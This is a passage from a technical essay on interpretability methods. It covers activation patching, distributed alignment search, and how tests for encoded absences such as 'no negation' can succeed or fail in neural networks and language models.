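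*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this pattern for circuits in general. It starts from a clean input that produces the behaviour of interest and a corrupted input that doesn't. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run, called noising, tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run, called denoising, tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. If the behaviour requires both A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either A or B is enough, noising only one doesn't break the behaviour, but denoising either one restores it.

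Noising and denoising can each install or remove an absence, depending on which input is clean. For the conjunction network's "true" output, the clean input is (1, 1), so noising installs an absence. For a favourable review label, the clean input is "the food was good", so noising removes the absence of "not". Researchers therefore have to report whether the swap added or removed the feature, as well as which input they treated as clean.

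Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that noising and denoising measure different quantities. Their difference is an interaction term, which shows how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the network. For a subspace that holds the first feature, with clean input (1, 1) and corrupted input (0, 0), the term is

output(both present) − output(only first present) − output(only second present) + output(neither present)

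Counting "true" as 1 and "false" as 0, the interaction term is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Noising has an effect of 1 and denoising has an effect of 0, so the interaction accounts for the whole difference between them. If we measure the sum h₁ + h₂ instead, the term is 1.88 − 1.28 − 0.60 + 0 = 0 and both directions have an effect of 1.28, so the asymmetry in the conjunction network comes entirely from the threshold at 1.8. This agrees with the paper's result that the interaction is zero when the later computation only multiplies by constants and adds.

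In language models, denoising and noising can give very different results. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Some of its attention heads, called name movers, help copy the right name to the end. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much each head increased the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. One name mover ranked first under denoising, with an effect of 2.575, but its effect under noising was only 0.294, so researchers who used only noising might have overlooked it.

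The two methods agreed much better when the clean and corrupted inputs were similar. For a subject–verb agreement task in which one word changed between singular and plural, the two rankings of GPT-2 small's heads correlated at 0.996. For the name task, with less similar inputs, the correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. This is a reason to test absences on closely matched pairs, but less similar pairs are also needed to show that the subspace separates the feature from everything else. If two inputs differ only in the feature, swapping the entire activation vector would pass the test too.

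### When removing an absence changes nothing

In the base (0, 0), both features are missing, and each absence is sufficient to keep the output false. The output is therefore overdetermined, and removing only one absence leaves it false. A researcher who tested the absences one at a time might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Similarly, if Anna had also left her plant in a dark cupboard, neither watering it alone nor moving it to the window alone would have saved it.

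Swapping both features together shows the dependence. The first feature's content comes from the source (1, 0) and the second's from the source (0, 1). The two projections are (0.94, 0.34) and (−0.34, 0.94), and adding both to the base's (0, 0) gives (0.60, 1.28). These coordinates sum to 1.88 and the output becomes true, even though the network outputs "false" on the base and on each source. Since neither swap had this effect alone, both absences helped keep the output false.

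The joint swap has to be compared with the single swaps, because if swapping the first feature alone had changed the output, the joint swap would have provided no evidence about the second. Geiger and colleagues train on both kinds of swap, choosing at random between swapping one variable and swapping two from separate sources. Joint swaps need to be scored separately, because pooling the results would hide the comparison.

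A researcher can also start from the base (0, 1), where the second feature is already present. Removing the first absence then changes the output, which shows that this absence can make a difference. This result doesn't settle whether the first absence was a cause of the output on (0, 0), where removing it alone doesn't change the output.

Null results of this kind are likely to be common for absences, because most inputs lack most features. If an output requires five features, each present in half of all inputs, only one in 16 of the inputs that lack the first feature has the other four. On the rest, removing the absence of the first feature doesn't change the output, however strongly the network depends on that absence.

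### Causes that one-at-a-time tests miss

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research systematically misses such causes. Most experiments in the field change one component and check whether the output changes. They therefore rely on a counterfactual notion of cause, in which C causes E only if E would not have happened without C. In a standard counterexample from philosophy, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks shatter it together. The bottle would have broken even if only one of them had thrown, so neither throw counts as a cause under this definition.

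Mueller describes how this could happen in a network where two neurons both excite a third, whose activation levels off near 1. Either neuron alone might bring it to 0.99, and the two together to almost exactly 1. Switching off both might bring the activation close to zero, but switching off one lowers it by less than 0.01, so a search that tests each neuron separately would find almost no effect.

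Preemption is a related case in which one cause keeps another from acting. Suppose Suzy's rock breaks a bottle a moment before Billy's would have. GPT-2 small has backup heads that are like Billy's rock, because they take over when researchers ablate the name movers. Mueller expects a simple ablation to find the primary component and miss the backup, but it finds the primary component only if the backup compensates incompletely. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which later components made up for about 70% of the lost effect, which leaves the original component visible but makes it look less important.

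Later results suggest that noising can make the primary component seem to matter little. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) used noising to score the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small. The name movers scored only 0.14, while the backups scored 0.74. They then repeated the test while holding later components, which they call witnesses, at their values from the original run, so that the witnesses could not react to the change. This time the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

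Holding witnesses fixed would not help with the input (0, 0). The second absence was already sufficient before the first was removed, and fixing the second feature at its original value would only keep it absent. In a case like this, the researcher has to change both features at once.

Mueller's remedy is to activate inactive components as well as ablate active ones. This is enough in the conjunction network, where removing one absence from (0, 0) has no effect but installing either absence into (1, 1) changes the output. The remedy can fail in a network whose output is true when at least two of three features are present. Installing one absence into (1, 1, 1) leaves two features present, so the output stays true. Removing one absence from (0, 0, 0) leaves only one present, so the output stays false. Only joint swaps, or base inputs in which some features are present and others absent, reveal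 the dependence.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical because GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. The method in *Slaying the Hydra* learns which groups are worth testing, starting with large groups and moving to smaller ones. This gave better results than training on single heads throughout on all three language models in the study. The study only dealt with whole attention heads, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for subspaces, which also have to be found.

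Joint tests can also mislead, because two changes that both matter may cancel out and leave a joint swap with no effect. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising the heads outside the known circuit for the name task lowered the preference for the right name by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when they had already noised the circuit.

Mueller also points out that causal dependence doesn't always carry through a chain of events. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, in the conjunction network on (0, 0), removing the first absence raises the sum from 0 to 1.28 but doesn't change the output, even though the output depends on the sum. Measuring only the output would miss the effect on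 the sum, which is easy to measure.

Networks compute with continuous quantities, so researchers can measure small changes instead of waiting for the output to flip. Mueller argues that they can still miss redundant components, because each one's effect may be very small and researchers usually discard effects below some threshold. Mueller also argues against accepting a few missed causes to keep the search manageable, because networks may encode some kinds of phenomena more redundantly than others, and the omissions would then bias the overall findings. Absences that are individually sufficient for an output are a plausible example of phenomena that networks encode more redundantly, since they often occur together.

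Researchers are less certain how often trained language models contain true overdetermination. In 2024, Mueller knew of examples of preemption in large language models, but no examples of several components acting at once when each would have been sufficient by itself. Effects in networks often add up, so each component makes a measurable contribution. Later evidence from GPT-2 small is mixed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were intact, as expected if effects add up. But the effect of another backup head rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were gone.

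Swapping a learned subspace doesn't avoid these problems, because it changes the network in only one place. Mueller suggests that edits to a single layer can miss preempted causes in later layers. A subspace swap also leaves the complement unchanged. If the complement also encodes the absence of "not", or if a later layer recomputes it from the words of the review, removing the absence from the subspace may not change the label, even though the label depends on that absence.

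## Learning the subspace, and what the searches found

In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which subspace to swap. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn one. The method rotates the activation vectors, swaps a subspace, measures how far the network's outputs differ from what a high-level model predicts, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the difference.

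### Training a rotation

For the variable Negation in the restaurant reviews, the search would go as follows.

1. Freeze the trained network. Its weights stay the same throughout, so the search can't train the network itself to use negation.
2. Write down the high-level model. Here the label depends on Negation and on whether the other words express praise or criticism.
3. Build pairs of base and source inputs, and work out what each swap should produce. For the base "the food was not good" and the source "the soup was good", the high-level model sets Negation to "false" and predicts "favourable".
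4. Start with an arbitrary rotation, written as an orthogonal matrix R, and assign the first k rotated coordinates to Negation. Swap those coordinates for each pair, compare the network's output with the prediction, and change R slightly to reduce the mismatch. Repeat over many pairs.
5. Fix R and compute interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on pairs that played no part in the training.

In symbols, training looks for the R that minimises

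Σ CE( N(base, source, R), H(base, source) )

where the sum runs over all pairs, N is the network's output after the swap and H is the output that the high-level model predicts. CE is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the predicted output. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total, and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30.

IIA would be a poor quantity to train on, as the conjunction network shows. There R has only one free number, the angle of the first axis. At 0 degrees the axis is the first neuron, and one of the sixteen swaps fails because its sum is 1.54 and needs to be more than 1.8. Turning the axis to 10 degrees raises that sum to 1.74, but accuracy stays at 15 out of 16. All sixteen swaps succeed from about 14 degrees, where the sum passes 1.8, to about 23 degrees, where a different swap starts to fail. A small turn of the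 axis usually leaves accuracy unchanged, so gradient descent gets no signal from it, whereas cross-entropy changes smoothly with the sum. Any angle between about 14 and 23 degrees gives a perfect IIA, so a perfect score doesn't single out the 20 degrees that the designers chose.

Training can also get stuck, depending on the matrix it starts from. Geiger and colleagues ran each search three times from different random starts and reported the best result.

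### What the researcher still chooses

The search learns only the rotation. The researcher chooses the high-level model, the layer, the position in the text and the number of dimensions, k.

The result can depend on which layer is searched. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) used DAS to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". At the last position of the prompt, just before the MLP block of layer 18, swapping the subspace that encodes the starting month gave an IIA above 95%. Just after that block, IIA was about 80 points lower, because the model had begun to combine the month with the number. Someone who searched only after the block could have concluded that the model had no variable for the month. So failing to find a subspace for an absence in one layer is weak evidence that the absence doesn't matter.

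Feucht and colleagues tried every number of subspace dimensions, k, from 1 to 8 for months and weekdays, and from 1 to 16 for hours and ordinary addition. The largest k usually did best. Trying every size becomes impractical when a subspace might have hundreds of dimensions.

Boundless DAS, from Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, learns k together with the rotation. Each variable gets a stretch of the rotated coordinates between two movable boundaries, b₁ and b₂. The share of coordinate i that comes from the source is

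M(i) = sigmoid((i − b₁)/β) × sigmoid((b₂ − i)/β)

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β controls how gradual the rise is. With boundaries at 0 and 3 and β = 1, the second coordinate takes 64% of its value from the source and the fourth takes 26%. With β = 0.1, these shares are almost exactly 100% and 0%. Training starts with a large β so that gradient descent can move the boundaries, then lowers β. For the final test, every share becomes either 0% or 100%, which makes the operation an ordinary subspace swap.

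Wu and colleagues tried this on Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt asked it to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, and Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. One high-level model had two true-or-false variables, "the price is above the lower bound" and "the price is below the upper bound", and its output was "yes" when both were true. This model has the same form as the conjunction network, except that no price can fail both conditions, so a "no" never has two sufficient causes in an unaltered run.

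IIA reached or exceeded 0.85 for this model and for a simpler one with only the lower bound. It peaked at about 0.72 for two rival models, one built on the midpoint of the range and the other on the range as a whole. Random rotations scored about 0.50 for the true-or-false models and 0.60 for the rivals, so the true-or-false models beat their baseline by about 0.35 or more, and the rivals by only about 0.12.

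### Equal and unequal pairs

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on hierarchical equality. The network receives two pairs of objects and has to output "true" if the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. The right answer is therefore "true" for (A, A, B, B), where both pairs match, and for (A, B, C, D), where neither does, but "false" for (A, B, C, C), where only the second pair matches. The high-level model has one variable for the equality of each pair, and "unequal" serves as the absent value. If the base is (A, A, B, B) and the source's first pair is unequal, swapping in the source's value for the first variable should change the output from "true" to "false".

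In the equality task, changing either variable changes the output, whatever the value of the other. This makes it an easier test, because the overdetermination that hid absences in the conjunction network can't occur.

The network was small, with three hidden layers, and solved the task perfectly. For comparison, Geiger and colleagues tried two ways of assigning each variable to a group of neurons. One was a search through windows of adjacent neurons. The other took the learned rotation and replaced it with the nearest assignment of whole neurons. The best DAS result in the network with 16 neurons per layer was:

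| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Best window of neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Neurons nearest to a learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

DAS reached a perfect score with eight dimensions for each variable, which together used up the whole layer. It still reached 0.97 with two dimensions each, so the result didn't depend on swapping large parts of the layer.

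The comparison with neurons is less decisive. The second neuron method beat the window search by 0.13 in the first layer, so the window search had missed better groups. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and a different search, which matches variables to individual neurons by comparing the effects of swapping them. This search can choose neurons from several layers and adjust the strength of each change instead of only making plain swaps. It reached an average IIA of 0.993 without any rotation, against 0.997 for DAS. The original gap between 0.60 and 1.00 therefore shows more about the window search than about whether neurons can serve as axes for this task.

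The new experiment also settles a doubt about the 2023 scores, which the captions describe as accuracies on training data even though Geiger and colleagues had set aside 19,200 pairs for testing. Chang and colleagues used held-out pairs and scored those that change the variable separately from those that don't. DAS reached at least 0.993 on both kinds, so swaps that should do nothing had not inflated its average. Chang and colleagues did not give separate scores for changes from equal to unequal and changes from unequal to equal.

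### Swapping in "no negation"

In the second experiment, one variable represents whether a negation is present. In the task, MoNLI, BERT (an early language model) receives two sentences that differ in one word and must predict whether the first entails the second. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "a man is talking to someone in a car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the pattern, so "the people are not playing sitars" does not entail "the people are not playing instruments", since they might be playing drums.

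The high-level model computes whether the first word entails the second, checks for a negation, and reverses the answer if there is one. With the sitar sentences as the base and the taxi sentences as the source, swapping in Negation = "false" should change the output from "neutral" (no entailment) to "entails", because a sitar is an instrument. Swapping a negation into the taxi sentences should change "entails" to "neutral". As in the equality task, changing Negation alone always changes the predicted output.

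Geiger and colleagues searched only the vector of a special token at the start of the input, which the final classifier reads. At layer 9 of 12, DAS reached 1.00 with 256 of the 768 dimensions for negation and another 256 for the relation between the words. The same sizes gave 0.67 at layer 7 and 0.86 at layer 11. The neurons nearest to the learned rotation scored 0.51. The paper's scores for the window search on BERT match those for the equality network in all nine places, which looks like a copying error.

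The paper's accuracy scores pool swaps that install "no negation" with swaps that insert a negation, swaps of the word relation, and swaps of both variables at once, rather than scoring each kind separately. Pooling hardly matters when the score is 1.00. Training used 24,000 examples, and a score that rounds to 1.00 allows at most 120 failures, so installing the absence must have worked almost every time unless such swaps were very rare. With 64 dimensions for each variable, the score was 0.96, which allows up to 1,080 failures, and these could have been concentrated in one direction of swap, such as installing "no negation".

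*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) traces how a negation suppresses the original answer to a factual prompt and promotes alternatives. It uses DAS to test whether the category of the answer and the preference for a particular candidate have separate causal roles. The learned subspaces describe the effects of a negation that is present, so they are not evidence about how the model represents the absence of one.

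### Taking a subspace apart

A subspace can pass every swap test and still not hold the variable in the high-level model. Suppose BERT stores the words "taxi" and "car" side by side and computes only later whether one entails the other. Swapping both words would then have the same effect as swapping a variable that represents their relation.

To check for this, Geiger and colleagues froze the first rotation and trained a second one inside the subspace it had found, looking for a subspace half the size that held the identity of a single word. In BERT they found one, with an IIA of up to 0.98 at layer 9, so the apparent variable for entailment was a record of two words. When they used the same procedure on the equality network to look for the identity of the first object, the IIA was about 0.50, no better than chance. That network had retained whether the objects were equal but not which objects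 they were.

The paper reports no such test for the negation subspace. The subspace would pass the swap tests whether it holds a general value for "no negation" or a record of particular words from which later layers compute that no negation is present.

As a further control, Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to equality networks with random weights, which had learned nothing and got 50% of the answers right. In small networks, the search could not raise IIA. When the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, IIA rose, because a larger layer contains more random structure for the search to exploit. They took this as a sign that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. The result for large layers is less reassuring, since layers in language models have thousands of dimensions, and a non-linear alignment map would give the search even more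 freedom. The random rotations that Wu and colleagues used as a baseline don't address this problem, because they involve no training.

### Sentences with a missing filler

In linguistics, a filler is a phrase that has moved from its usual place and left a gap. In "What did the student read?", "what" is the filler, and the gap comes after "read", where the object would normally be. "Did the student read" has no filler, so it still needs an object. A language model therefore has to use the absence of a filler to predict whether an object will follow.

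Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, gave this variable the name FILLER_PRESENT, with the values 0 and 1. They studied a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child hears by the age of 12. The base had no filler, so the model should expect a word such as "him", and the source had one, so it should expect a question mark. For each of the 12 layers and six positions in the sentence, they trained a one-dimensional subspace and measured how far the swap moved the prediction:

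ODDS = log [P(him) / P(?)] before the swap + log [P(?) / P(him)] after the swap

If "him" is nine times as likely as the question mark before the swap and one-ninth as likely afterwards, the score is 4.4 with natural logarithms. For questions, the best layer's score rose from about 0.8 after one million tokens of training to about 3 after 10 million and 10.6 after 100 million. A subspace trained on questions also scored 6.2 on sentences such as "The author, the teacher liked", and one trained on those sentences scored 7.8 on questions. So the subspace holds something more general than the word "what", but less general than a single rule for all fillers.

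Unlike IIA, this score doesn't require the prediction to change. If "him" were a million times as likely as the alternative before the swap and a thousand times as likely after it, the score would be 6.9, even though the model would still predict "him".

All these swaps put a filler into a sentence that lacked one, and none did the reverse to create an absence. Desai and Nair acknowledge that they didn't test whether the model detects when no filler is present. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) swaps both ways, in separate runs. It matches prompts about entities that Gemma 2 2B knows with prompts about entities it doesn't know, and swaps single directions between them across 148 pairs. These directions come from a dictionary, though, so the experiment doesn't show how a DAS subspace would perform.

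Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) included fillers in their study of four models and fifteen languages, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. Their English pairs contrast "I know that she saw", where an object should follow, with "I know what she saw", where the sentence can end. They trained one-dimensional subspaces in one language and tested each on 100 new pairs in the others. The subspaces transferred across languages, and transferred better between languages with similar syntax.

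They also ran two controls, one that kept the sentences but replaced the expected continuations with unrelated words, and another that tried each subspace on a different grammatical construction. Both had significantly weaker effects than the transfer between languages, which is good evidence that the subspaces don't simply push the model towards any output. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), a study of sentences in which grammar blocks a filler, used a stricter control. For every site, it trained a second intervention on the same pairs with the labels flipped, to measure how much training could achieve with the wrong targets.

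Such controls are necessary because DAS is trained to produce large effects. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) re-examined the published scores of CausalGym, a set of 29 grammatical tasks for models of nine sizes. DAS scored higher than swapping the entire activation vector in 251 of 261 cases, while the other methods did so in 112 of 1,740. If swapping one part of the vector changes the output more than swapping all of it, the size of the effect can't directly measure how much the network normally relies on that part.

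### Carries that are not there

Addition also has a natural absent value, a carry of 0. Chang and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time, to add two four-digit binary numbers using a 16-dimensional internal state. DAS found subspaces for the three internal carries with an average IIA of 0.991, with equal weight on swaps that change the carry and swaps that leave it alone.

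By contrast, the search mostly failed on a large language model. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) applied Boundless DAS to Olmo-3-7B as it worked through additions in writing. The additions in each pair differed in whether there was a carry into one column, and a swap succeeded only if it changed that digit of the answer and no other. Swaps succeeded in 1.6% of 64 held-out pairs at an early stage of post-training and in 12.5% at the final stage. Yet simple classifiers could read the carry from the same model's activations. Dalton points out that the search may have been run in the wrong place or trained badly, or that Olmo may not use carries in the way the high-level model assumes. The failure therefore doesn't show that the absence of a carry is irrelevant to Olmo's answers.

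### Sorting the inputs and narrowing the search

When IIA is neither high nor near chance, the high-level model may be right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li and colleagues group inputs when swaps between them succeed in both directions, which can lead to a better hypothesis. In their logic task, "(A and B) or C", the first grouping showed that a subspace thought to hold the answer actually held C. They then added "A and B" to the high-level model as a variable and searched again. An early site for this variable gave another imperfect score, and in one of the resulting groups A was always false. When A is false, "A and B" is false whatever B is, so a subspace for A alone can look like one for "A and B". Repeating the procedure recovered the full structure, starting from a high-level model with only the output.

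The method also trains a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, so the boundary also covers untested inputs. Li and colleagues tried this on Gemma-2-2B, which had to recall a detail from one of ten short descriptions. They hypothesized that whole activation vectors carried the position of the relevant description, and tested this by swapping the vectors. Only 24% of input pairs passed in both directions. A simple rule assigned inputs asking about the first three descriptions or the last to the successful group, and 90% of swaps among these inputs succeeded. A classifier that used dictionary features raised this to 98%. For absences, the method could show in which contexts a subspace for "no negation" works.

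A search can also find high-scoring subspaces for several rival explanations. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* used Boundless DAS to compare three explanations of how models choose a pronoun for a person in a text. The model might recall the pronoun given for that person, repeat the most recent pronoun, or follow a stereotype about the person's occupation. On a dataset designed to isolate the first explanation, the study found subspaces in Qwen2.5-7B that scored at least 0.93 for each of the three. It concludes that the mechanisms coexist, and a combination of them accounted for 91% to 99.5% of predictions across the language models tested. But the subspaces for recall and stereotype behaved alike on other datasets, so the three high scores did not correspond to three clearly separate variables.

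All these comparisons multiply the number of searches, so speed matters. PLOT, the method of Chang and colleagues, first records how swapping each candidate site changes the network's output and how changing each variable changes the high-level model's output. It then uses optimal transport, a technique for matching two collections with the least total mismatch, to pair sites with variables that have similar effects. DAS then has to run only at the selected sites. In the binary addition network, this cut the time from 54.7 to 15.2 seconds with no loss of accuracy. For multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2-2B, where a full search covers 26 layers, it cut the time from about 510 minutes to 25, while average IIA fell from 0.896 to 0.875. IIA fell more for the variable that records which option is correct, from 0.922 to 0.881.

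## Which changes of coordinates leave the result unchanged

Distributed alignment search works on the activations that a layer produces. The same network could carry the same information with different activations. For example, one neuron's activation could be twice as large if the next layer gave it half the weight. If a swap reveals something about the network's computation, the swap's result should stay the same after such a change.

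### Rewriting the activations

We can derive what happens directly from the swap formula. Suppose we rewrite every activation vector h as

y = Ah + c

where A is an invertible matrix, which can rotate, stretch or slant the axes, and c is a fixed vector, which moves the location of zero. The later layers first recover h by computing A⁻¹(y − c) and then continue as before, so the outputs stay the same. We also rewrite the projection P as APA⁻¹, which converts a vector to the old coordinates, projects it and converts it back. The swap becomes

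y_new = y_base + APA⁻¹(y_source − y_base)

Both vectors in the brackets contain c, so it cancels and leaves A(h_source − h_base). The A⁻¹ then cancels this A:

y_new = Ah_base + c + AP(h_source − h_base) = Ah_new + c

This is h_new in the new coordinates, so the later layers produce the same output. Geiger and colleagues prove a more general result for any invertible change of a causal model's variables. Overwriting a new variable then corresponds to converting the old variables to the new ones, overwriting that variable and converting back.

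P depends only on the subspace and its complement, so the choice of axes inside either one has no effect. The version of DAS in *MIB* (2025), an interpretability benchmark, can therefore save computation by learning only the k perpendicular vectors that span the subspace, instead of the full rotation.

Reversing a direction also leaves the result of a swap unchanged. In the conjunction network, the coordinate along (0.94, 0.34) is 1 when the first feature is present. The coordinate along the reversed direction, (−0.94, −0.34), is −1, and multiplying the two gives the same vector as before. Under the definition of Hesse and colleagues, reversing a direction turned an encoded absence into an encoded presence. A swap doesn't have this problem because it takes the absent value from the source, whatever its sign.

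Adding a constant to a neuron's activation, and adjusting the next layer to compensate, changes the result of zero ablation but not of a swap. The network that rates reviews computes 5 − h stars, where the neuron's activation h is 4 with "not" and 1 without it. If we replace h with y = h + 3 and have the next layer compute 8 − y, every rating stays the same. Zero ablation gives 5 stars in the original version and 8 in the new one, while swapping in the value from a review without "not" gives 4 stars in both. Mean ablation also gives the same result in both, because the average shifts by 3 too, but that result depends on the reference set and is 2.5 stars only if half the reviews in it contain "not".

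### What the swap holds fixed

The derivation moved the complement along with the subspace. If we keep the subspace and change only the complement, the result can change.

In the conjunction network's tilted coordinates, the result of swapping the first axis from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 0) depends on the choice of complement. If the complement is the second axis, the difference (1, 1) splits into (1, 0) in the subspace and (0, 1) in the complement, so the swap gives (1, 0). If the complement is instead the diagonal through (1, 1), the whole difference lies in the complement and the swap changes nothing.

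Holding the diagonal fixed amounts to swapping a different variable, the first feature minus the second. That difference is 0 for both (0, 0) and (1, 1). Other pairs show how this can affect the output:

| Base | Source | Second axis as complement | Diagonal as complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0), false | (0, 0), false |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1), false | (1, 1), true |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1), false | (1, 1), true |

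In the second row, swapping in the absence of the first feature should make the output false. With the diagonal as the complement, the output stays true, so the absence appears not to matter. In the third row, neither input has the first feature, so the swap should change nothing, but the output becomes true. The other 14 of the 16 possible swaps still give the right output.

The high-level model determines the choice of complement here because it includes the second feature as something to hold fixed. In a language model, the complement has to carry everything about a sentence except its negation, and a high-level model with a few variables specifies little of that. A 50-dimensional subspace of a 1,000-neuron layer has infinitely many possible complements, and specifying one takes 47,500 numbers. A search limited to rotations avoids this choice because it always uses the complement at right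 angles to the subspace.

### Right angles can disappear

Whether two directions are perpendicular depends on how each neuron's activation is scaled. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular because their dot product is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Doubling the second coordinate turns them into (1, 2) and (1, −2), whose dot product is 1 − 4 = −3, so they are no longer perpendicular. If one direction carried the feature and the other carried everything else, a rotation could separate them before the doubling but not after it.

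The conjunction network shows what this can do to a search. Double the weights into its second neuron and halve the weight out of it, so that it outputs "true" when y₁ + y₂/2 is greater than 1.8. Every input still produces the same output as before. In the original network, an axis at 20 degrees passed all sixteen swaps. In the rescaled network, two of the swaps make incompatible demands:

- Putting the first feature from (1, 1) into (0, 1) should make the output true. This works only if the axis lies between about 16 and 46 degrees.
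- Putting the first feature from (1, 0) into (1, 1) should leave the output true. This works only if the axis lies between about −66 and 12.5 degrees.

No angle satisfies both, so a one-dimensional rotation search can reach at most 15 out of 16, which the first neuron achieves by itself. The same search finds a perfect match in one network and an imperfect match in another that computes the same function. The effect may be less clear in a larger layer, where a search with more dimensions might find another subspace that passes.

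Allowing any invertible matrix as the alignment map removes the discrepancy. If a matrix W works for the activations h, then WA⁻¹ works for Ah, so a match exists in both networks or in neither. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses this form of DAS. But the complement must now be learned as well as the subspace. For the 256-dimensional negation subspace in BERT's 768-dimensional layer, this doubles the number of free parameters from 131,072 to 262,144. The extra parameters make it easier to fit accidental patterns, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, argue that even rotations can fit spurious features.

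### Which changes trained networks allow

The conjunction network has no activation function in its hidden layer, so we can apply any invertible matrix there and undo it in the next layer. Most trained networks allow fewer changes of coordinates.

A ReLU neuron computes max(0, z). For any positive number a, max(0, az) = a × max(0, z), so we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a and divide its outgoing weights by a without changing the function. A negative factor doesn't work. If z = 3 and a = −1, the left side of the equation is 0 and the right side is −3. General rotations also fail, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. A ReLU layer with 1,000 neurons allows 1,000 independent rescalings, and most of them don't keep perpendicular directions perpendicular. Smooth activation functions such as GELU don't allow these exact rescalings.

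In a transformer's residual stream, the main constraint comes from normalisation, which rescales the vector before each component reads it. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which depends only on the vector's length, so rotating before or after the division gives the same result. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction with all coordinates equal, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. For example, subtracting the average turns (3, 1) into (1, −1). Flipping the sign of the second coordinate after the subtraction gives (1, 1), but flipping it before gives (2, −2).

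Both kinds of normalisation usually then multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor, called a gain. Rotations mix coordinates with different gains, so they don't preserve the function unless someone first moves the gains into the neighbouring weights. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if the gains stay in place, the only rotations and reflections that preserve the function of an RMSNorm model are those that reorder the coordinates, flip any of their signs, or do both. This holds provided that no two coordinates have equal gains in every layer. All five public RMSNorm models that Sweeney checked met this condition. With LayerNorm, the changes can still reorder the coordinates, but they must flip all the signs or none.

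Permitted changes of coordinates shifted the raw outputs of seven models by at most 0.00013. Flipping individual signs in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, shifted its outputs by 105.8. Sweeney also listed the ten coordinates that mattered most to the output in four language models. After a permitted relabelling, the models behaved the same, but the new lists shared no coordinates with the old ones. Converting the new labels back to the old ones recovered all ten. A claim such as "coordinate 17 is off when there is no negation" therefore means little without a fixed labelling. A subspace swap still gives the same result, as long as the subspace is relabelled in the same way.

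*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that once RMSNorm's gains are moved into the weights, any rotation of the residual stream's coordinates leaves the result unchanged. So does multiplying them all by the same positive number, because RMSNorm removes the scale. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that LayerNorm can be rewritten as RMSNorm by also moving the mean subtraction into the weights, so rotations leave the result unchanged in LayerNorm models too.

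All these changes to the residual stream preserve right angles, so a rotation search there can choose from the same swaps before and after the change. Training may still end at a different swap, because AdamW, a common training algorithm, keeps separate statistics for each coordinate, and Sweeney notes that general rotations do not preserve those statistics.

Searches inside an attention head are less reliable. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) points out that transformers as a whole don't allow arbitrary invertible changes of basis, but the internal spaces of attention heads allow continuous changes. A head takes weighted averages of vectors called values and multiplies them by an output matrix. We can therefore multiply all the values by any invertible matrix without changing the head's output, as long as we change the output matrix to undo it.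 This can stretch the space in any direction, so a rotation search on the values can give different results for two versions of a model that produce the same outputs.

### Choosing what counts as perpendicular

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't specify which complement to use. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) restates it in category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes combine. The restated condition doesn't involve lengths or angles either, so the preference for right angles comes from the search method.

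An inner product is a rule that turns two vectors into a number and so defines lengths and angles. The ordinary one multiplies matching coordinates and adds the products, but other weightings are possible. If the product of the second coordinates is weighted by ¼, (1, 2) and (1, −2) are perpendicular, because 1 × 1 + ¼ × 2 × (−2) = 0. The choice of inner product determines the orthogonal complement of every subspace.

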